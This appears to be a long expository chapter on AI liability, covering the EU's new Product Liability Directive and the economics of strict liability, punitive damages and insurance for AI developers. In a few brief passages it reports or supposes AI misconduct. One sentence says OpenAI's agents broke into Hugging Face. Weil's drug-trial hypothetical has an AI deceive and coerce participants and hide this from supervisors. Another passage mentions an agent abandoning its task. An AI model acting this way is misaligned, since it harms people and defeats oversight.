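Article 6 lists the harms that qualify for compensation. Personal injury now includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which matters for companion chatbots, though ordinary distress does not qualify. The destruction or corruption of data qualifies if the owner did not use the data for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of restoring them, but there may be no loss to compensate if they can restore them from a backup for free. A self-employed photographer has no claim under the directive for lost client files.

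Article 7 keeps the old test of defectiveness but adds circumstances that courts must consider, including the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release and, if the manufacturer kept control of the product after release, the moment when that control ended. It still does not set separate tests for manufacturing, design and warning defects. In *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), the European Law Institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, reads the test to mean that a claimant may not have to show that a safer version was possible, only that the software posed a danger the public was entitled not to face. Whether courts may weigh a product's benefits against its risks remains disputed. The Institute also cautions that some software errors are unavoidable, so an injury alone does not prove a defect. A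 general notice that AI can make mistakes would give a developer little protection, because under recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Article 11 keeps the old defence for defects that arose after release, but a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect came from software or an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Control includes the ability to supply updates. So if a chatbot gives correct doses in January and an update makes it give wrong ones in March, the developer is responsible for the March version. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired may have to pay for the resulting harm. It would not have to pay if it had supplied the repair and the owner had failed to install it.

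### Is a chatbot's answer only information?

Developers will probably rely on this sentence in Recital 13: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". The recital's examples are media files, e-books and the mere source code of software. A developer could argue that a wrong dose is information just as the horseradish tip was, since in both cases someone was harmed by acting on a sentence. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, anticipated this argument from *Krone*. He also gave a possible reply for models built into other products, which is that such a model might be a "related service". The directive treats related services, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system, as components.

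The European Law Institute uses three versions of the horseradish case to distinguish displaying information from generating it. If a social media platform shows a user's post with the wrong treatment time, the platform has only displayed information, like the newspaper. If the platform's AI system composes its own recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The platform is also liable if the system only selects a faulty post over many correct ones because it learned in training to prefer the longest treatment time.

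This seems the better reading of *Krone*. Printing a different column would not have changed the newspaper as an object, whereas a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers. But the Institute's distinction will be hard to apply when a chatbot searches the web and closely paraphrases one page that contains a mistake. The developer would say that the chatbot displayed the page's mistake, and the parent would say that it should have chosen a better page.

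A developer might instead argue that it provides a service, since the directive does not cover services as such. The Institute would ask who is using the software, based on who chose it, decides when to run it, enters the input and checks the output. It contrasts a person driving her own car with a passenger in a taxi. Someone typing questions into a chatbot is more like the driver, so the Institute concludes that a companion chatbot offered to consumers is clearly a product. When a hospital runs a cancer-detection system on a patient's tissue, the system is a product in a claim against its developer, but the hospital's reading of the result is a service. The Institute presents these criteria as tentative, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

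### Proving a defect in a complex system

Suppose a woman photographs a mole with an app that uses machine learning to detect skin cancer. The app tells her she does not need a doctor. Months later she learns that the mole was a melanoma that has spread. The app is one of the European Law Institute's examples, but the details below are invented.

She starts with the photograph, the app's answer and her diagnosis. If these make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She might ask for the company's test results, its error rates for similar moles and a record of the version she used. The company may have to compile new documents, and the court can order it to present them in an understandable form. The court can also take measures to keep trade secrets confidential. The law firm Reed Smith's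 *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls the court's power over how documents are presented a significant change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's documents.

If the company fails to disclose what the court ordered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the app is defective. If the company complies, she can still obtain that presumption by proving a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a duty to keep logs of how the system operated.

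Courts must also presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the harm. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes, like the one that injured Gladys Escola. A screening tool that misses a single melanoma is a weaker case, because even a good tool misses some. A chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose for a child is closer to an obvious malfunction.

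She may have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. It applies if, despite the disclosure, she would face excessive difficulties in proving the defect and she shows that the app is likely to be defective. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulties. She does not have to explain how the app works. Suppose the company's own tests show that the app misses 4% of melanomas on light skin and 15% on dark skin, and she has dark skin. A court could well find that the app is likely to be defective, and would then have to presume that it is.

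She must still show that the defect caused her injury. Once she has established the defect, the court must presume that it did if the harm is of a kind the defect typically causes. Late treatment is a typical result of a false all-clear. The company can rebut either presumption, for example by showing that her photograph was too blurred for any system to read, or that the cancer had already spread when she took it.

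As a general rule, Article 10 of the new directive requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Commentators who say that the directive reverses the burden of proof, as many do, are therefore wrong in general. Recital 48 even describes the lighter standard for complex cases as "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". If the burden were reversed, the woman could prove her injury and leave the company to show that its app was safe. Under Article 10, the company has to disprove an element only after she has established the facts that trigger a presumption of it.

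How much this helps depends on how judges interpret "likely". National courts often demand a high degree of probability, and the directive gives no figure for the lower standard. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna and one of the Institute's main authors, described this rule to Bertuzzi as a "loose cannon", since nobody can be sure what judges in each country will make of it. According to Reed Smith, the draft laws in Finland and Sweden describe the claimant's difficulties in less demanding terms than the directive does, and may therefore conflict with it.

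The presumptions are less useful when the injured person acted on what the system wrote. If a chatbot encourages a man to kill himself and he does, a court must decide whether his own decision, or bullying he suffered elsewhere, breaks the causal link between the chatbot and his death. The directive leaves that question to each country's law of causation, so families with similar cases could get different rulings in different countries.

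### Behaviour that nobody predicted

A manufacturer can avoid liability for a defective product through the development-risks defence if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. Under the 1985 version, only knowledge at the time the product went into circulation mattered. The new version also covers the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. A chatbot on the developer's own servers is still within that period, so the developer would have difficulty relying on ignorance at launch if researchers had published the flaw a year before the injury.

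When an AI system behaves in a way its developer did not foresee, the defence can be read in two ways, depending on what counts as the defect. The developer can argue that the defect is the particular behaviour, such as recommending a poison after a certain chain of harmless questions, and that it was undiscoverable if no available test would have revealed it. The claimant can argue that the defect is the model's tendency to produce dangerous answers that nobody can predict, which developers knew about before they released it. Recital 32 supports the claimant, stating that a company whose product can by design "develop unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay when such behaviour does harm.

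The developer can reasonably reply that Recital 32 explains how to decide whether a product is defective, while the defence matters only once a court has found that it is. If unpredictability always defeated the defence, it would be nearly useless to AI developers, and the legislators did not exclude them from it. Even so, the claimant should win most ordinary cases. Developers know that language models state false things confidently, and repeated testing can measure how often a model gets doses wrong, even if it cannot identify the next error. The defence is more plausible for a kind of failure that no one had seen in any model and no existing method could detect. Because the text does not mention cost, courts will also have to decide whether a flaw was discoverable if finding it would have required billions of test questions.

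Article 18 allows member states to depart from the defence. They may keep existing laws that deny it if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exceptions to it for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest, so a state could in principle deny the defence to some kinds of AI system. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence entirely. The law firm Covington lists nine states that had chosen by June 2026 to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, in some cases with exceptions for particular sectors.

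### Which products and which countries

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old directive still applies only to products released before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product released on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the date.

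"Placed on the market" means first supplied in the EU, so a chatbot launched in 2025 stays under the old rules unless it later changes substantially. Under recital 40, a product counts as newly supplied when its maker substantially modifies it through an update, or when it changes substantially through continuous learning. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, while a small correction would not. Developers and claimants are likely to dispute which changes qualify.

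A directive also needs national legislation to take effect between private parties. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished. Twelve states had prepared drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Where a state is late, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

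### The harms left to national law

The directive does not cover many of the harms associated with AI. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not count as damage, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system cannot claim under the directive, and neither can an investor who loses savings on a chatbot's advice. Companies cannot claim either. These victims must use other laws, which often means proving fault under national rules that differ between member states.

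In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made such fault-based claims easier without creating strict liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could have presumed that the breach had led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely. The defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

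The Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal in February 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its 2024 law regulating AI systems. But the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and penalties for breaking them, and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.

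Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison is a poor argument for a new law, because the 2024 directive already covers AI that injures people or damages their homes. She also called for rules on the testing and development of AI, where the law does have a real gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because only natural persons can. Even an individual harmed by a model still under development might fail, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service.

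## Would strict liability make AI developers take more care?

The new European rules will make it easier for injured people to collect damages from AI developers, and American plaintiffs want their courts to do the same. Such rules are meant to compensate the injured and also, as Justice Traynor argued, to prevent injuries, since a manufacturer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Economists have worked out when this reasoning holds.

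### How much care is enough?

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) assumes that society wants to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. If a company spends x on care, an accident has probability p(x) and would cause harm L. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A company should therefore keep adding precautions as long as each one costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which amounts to applying Learned Hand's inequality to each precaution in turn.

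Suppose a developer plans to release an AI agent that could do $1 billion of damage to strangers. The figures are invented.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| $10 million | 2% | $20 million | $30 million |
| $30 million | 1.5% | $15 million | $45 million |

Spending $10 million prevents $30 million of expected harm, but spending another $20 million prevents only $5 million more. Spending $10 million is therefore best, even though it leaves a 2% chance of disaster.

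Under strict liability, the developer pays for its precautions and for any accident, so its expected costs are the totals in the last column and it spends $10 million on precautions. Under negligence, it spends the same amount if the courts treat that as reasonable care, because it then doesn't have to pay for accidents. Strict liability therefore produces no more care than negligence when the developer is solvent and the court is well informed.

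Strict liability can still change whether the developer releases the agent. Suppose the release is worth $25 million to the developer, which would spend $10 million on care, and the expected harm would still be $20 million. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for accidents, so it releases the agent and makes $15 million, while society loses $5 million. Under strict liability, it would bear the full $30 million and keep the agent off the market. A negligence court could ask whether a careful company would have released the agent at all, but courts rarely do. Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law does not count declining to build or deploy a system as a reasonable precaution. Shavell's analysis implies that this gap matters most for activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting.

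Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is a driver's glances at the rear-view mirror, which nobody can count after a crash. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the time its engineers spend investigating a strange test result before release. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, extends the point to research. Negligence law requires developers to adopt established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable. A developer that must pay for accidents regardless of fault has a reason to look for better methods. This is probably the best economic argument for strict liability in AI.

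### When the developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company treats a liability larger than its assets as if it were only as large as them.

Suppose the developer has $300 million available for damages. Under strict liability, spending nothing on care now has an expected cost of 5% of $300 million, or $15 million. Spending $10 million on care has an expected cost of $10 million plus 2% of $300 million, or $16 million. The developer therefore spends nothing on care. It also releases the agent, because the release is worth $25 million, more than the $15 million expected cost, and strangers face the full 5% risk.

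Negligence works better here because the developer can avoid all liability by spending $10 million, which is less than the $15 million it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. On these figures, strict liability makes a developer take care only if it has more than about $333 million to lose, while negligence does so above $200 million. This advantage depends on courts identifying the right precaution, which they may be unable to do for a new technology. No liability rule does much to deter a start-up with $50 million in the bank. The largest AI developers can pay for a $1 billion accident, but not for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

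### What negligence law already reaches

A developer in the United States can be liable for harm even if a court decides that its model is not a product. In a 2024 RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey found that developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. The duty covers how they develop, store, test and release their models. It could therefore apply to a company that lets thieves steal a dangerous model's weights, even though nobody has sold a product.

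Courts give much weight to industry custom when they decide what care is reasonable. If most leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, a company that skips the tests will find it hard to defend itself. Careful companies can thus raise the legal standard for their rivals by publishing what they do, though custom is less helpful when the whole industry is careless.

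The law is less certain when a third party misuses a model. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable, but "foreseeable" can be read broadly or narrowly. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey note that public debate about AI misuse makes the misuse easier to call foreseeable, while the novelty of many of the dangers makes it harder. They expect states to differ on this, as states have over guns.

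In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence against the many scholars who want a stricter standard. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal its contents. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though all it did was build a model that teaches well. Ramakrishnan is more broadly concerned that developers receive only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose that releasing the agent in the example above also brought $20 million in benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. The release would then be worth $45 million to society against a cost of $30 million, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it.

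Weil responds that governments should subsidise useful AI directly, because letting developers impose risks on strangers is a poorly targeted subsidy. That is sound in principle, but a legislature can introduce strict liability without passing the subsidy. The theft also shows that the dispute is partly about which harms strict liability should cover. A statute could impose it for harm done by an AI agent acting on its own and leave misuse by humans to negligence law.

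Ramakrishnan also points out that, under either rule, fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Under negligence, a worrying test result can become evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. Strict liability weakens this motive, since the developer is liable regardless of what it knew, but a company may still prefer not to create records that help a plaintiff prove what its model did. Ramakrishnan concludes that, because society relies heavily on developers to discover these risks, the government or neutral experts must check their work in advance.

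### Should the law judge the company or the machine?

Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), compare product liability with the law of agency. Under agency law, the person or firm that uses the system would be its principal and would be liable for what it does, much as an employer is liable for an employee's acts. This is appealing when a bank's AI agent damages a stranger's files, because the bank chose the task and profits from it. But an employer is generally liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and the law has no settled test for when a machine has done so. Employers can also escape liability when an employee abandons the job for personal purposes. The same exception might apply to an AI agent that abandoned its task to pursue some other goal, so the principal might escape liability for the kind of agent people have most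 reason to fear.

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Ryan Abbott proposes asking whether a machine that takes over a person's work behaved as a reasonable person would have. A human driver who hits a pedestrian pays only if he drove carelessly, so making the manufacturer of a safer self-driving car pay for every accident would discourage people from switching to it. But machines and people make different mistakes. A car that crashes half as often as people do may still brake for shadows, which no reasonable driver does. Courts that judge each accident separately will find the car negligent despite its better record, but if they judge the record as a whole, the victim of an absurd error recovers nothing. Ramakrishnan classes Abbott's rule as a form of strict liability, since the company would pay for the machine's lapse however careful the company had been.

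In "Robot Ipsa Loquitur" (2019), Bryan Casey still focuses on the company's conduct but makes its carelessness easier to prove. The title refers to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the doctrine the majority used to infer negligence in *Escola*. The doctrine suits plaintiffs who cannot find out how a robot works or afford experts to explain it. But the inference is fair only if such accidents seldom happen without carelessness, and language models make mistakes even when their developers have been careful. If a jury infers negligence from every wrong answer, it is in effect applying strict liability.

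Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower version that largely avoids this objection. If a model behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, such as by encouraging a child to kill himself, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence. A stronger form would require the developer to prove it had been careful. An ordinary factual error would not trigger the rule, though recommending a tenfold overdose might.

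### Making small accidents pay for catastrophes

None of these rules deals with a disaster so large that nobody can pay for it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) offers the most developed proposal. Its first part is strict liability for advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Chatbots are in common use, but training the most powerful models may count as uncommon because few companies do it. A judge might be less willing to find that the second condition is met, because experts disagree about how much risk remains after careful testing.

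The second part is a new use of punitive damages. Since no court can collect for a catastrophe after it happens, Weil would charge the developer for the risk when its system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been worse. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion.

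Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophe, $2 billion in this example. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, $100,000, and CT is the total compensable harm, $10 million, so CP/CT is 1/100. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms. If EP equals EA, each plaintiff receives $20 million in punitive damages. A plaintiff whose EP was half the average would receive $10 million.

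When the developer decided to release the system, its expected punitive damages were $2 billion only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a 10% chance, they were $200 million. The formula can correct for this, because Weil defines CT as expected harm. With a 10% chance of a $10 million accident, CT is $1 million, each plaintiff's award rises to $200 million, and the total is $20 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which gives the $2 billion total. An award of $20 billion would bankrupt most developers, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

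Judges would have to change a good deal of law to make such awards. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. Their size is also a problem, because in the drug example they are 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that a ratio of ten or more will seldom be constitutional. Weil replies that state courts can revise the doctrine and that legislatures could do so sooner, giving developers clear notice before the first case. Legislation could remove the malice requirement, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

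The estimate of N can also be disputed. If the jury believed an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2% they would rise to $20 billion. Weil suggests that evaluators could estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system was capable of taking it and then how likely it was to do so. He argues that regulators need such estimates too, and must make them before anyone has seen the system fail. That is true, but a regulator can require better security based on a rough estimate, while a jury has to set a specific sum.

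The most serious limit, which Weil himself identifies, is that the scheme depends on warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal the larger danger. A developer that expects none has little to fear from the scheme. Worse, a developer might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of the large one. The formula discourages this by giving weight to the connection between the two, but if no small accident occurs, there is no plaintiff to receive damages.

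### Can insurance fill the gap?

Compulsory insurance makes a judgment-proof developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. In the running example, if the developer spent $10 million on care, a policy covering the full $1 billion would cost about $20 million a year, assuming one year of risk and an insurer that only breaks even. Care and insurance together would cost $30 million, more than the $25 million the release is worth, so the developer would not go ahead.

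Compulsory liability insurance leads developers to take proper care only if the insurer can observe how careful they are. Without insurance, a developer with $500 million in assets might spend $10 million on care under strict liability, because that lowers its expected costs from $25 million to $20 million. If it must instead buy full insurance from a company that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it pays the same premium either way and the insurer pays for any accident, so it spends nothing on care. Shavell showed more generally that an insurance requirement can either restore proper care or eliminate it. Requiring developers to hold a minimum level of assets avoids this problem, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that it may also keep out small firms whose activities are worthwhile.

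Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model if it could neither buy this insurance at an affordable price nor raise enough capital to insure itself. This would in effect give insurers a veto, which would be valuable only if they understood the risk well enough to avoid arbitrary decisions.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits reactor owners' liability and requires them to carry private insurance. After an accident that exceeds this cover, all owners contribute to a common fund, so each has a financial interest in the safety of the others. Henson (2024), in *I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, recommends a similar arrangement for AI alongside strict liability. Weil rejects it because the public bears any loss above the limit. He argues that regulators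 can make up for the lost incentive in nuclear power because they know how to make reactors safe, but that nobody can write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Price-Anderson is a better model for compensating victims than for preventing the worst accidents.

Some commercial insurers are limiting cover for AI harms, while others are starting to offer it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a business's general liability policy may no longer cover harm done by its chatbot. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a system first, and the policy pays when performance falls below the expected level. This assessment is the kind of observation that Shavell's model requires, though an error rate is much easier to measure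 than a small chance of catastrophe.

Strict liability can also make customers pay for overlapping insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, observes that many accident victims already have health insurance. If developers must insure against the same injuries, customers pay for the second policy through higher prices, and could end up worse off even if strict liability made AI safer. The argument is strongest for ordinary injuries to a product's users. It is weaker for bystanders who buy nothing from the developer, and for catastrophes that health insurers could not cover either.

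### What happened when liability rose

Medical implants provide some evidence from outside AI. Vitek, whose jaw implants had failed in many patients, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers, and several stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2022) used this episode to measure how liability affects invention. They compared the change in patenting for implants with the change for other medical technologies over the same period, to account for general trends in medical research. The suppliers' legal risk caused a large drop in implant innovation. It had no significant effect on patenting in the polymers, which had many other uses.

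Like DuPont, the developer of a general AI model may respond to liability by withdrawing from a risky market. If a small medical app brings it little revenue and a large risk of lawsuits, its cheapest precaution may be to forbid medical uses. That would prevent some injuries but also deprive people of useful tools. However, implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, whereas an AI developer cannot withdraw from every risky use of its main product, so it has more reason to make the model safer.

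A second study suggests a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, linked lawsuits against leading medical-device firms to the new products those firms introduced. After litigation, both the defendants and other firms in the same device category introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms' patenting did not slow. The firms seem to have continued their research but become more reluctant to sell products based on it.

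These studies count patents and products, not injuries, so they cannot show whether patients lost good devices or were spared bad ones. Recent work on AI is mostly theoretical. In a model by Chen and colleagues, making developers pay damages greater than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can stop them from giving AI too much autonomy. It can also leave society better off, even if it reduces research spending. That supports part of Weil's case. But when research could specifically reduce the risk of extreme harm, no liability rule in the model produces the ideal result, and regulating that risk directly can do better.
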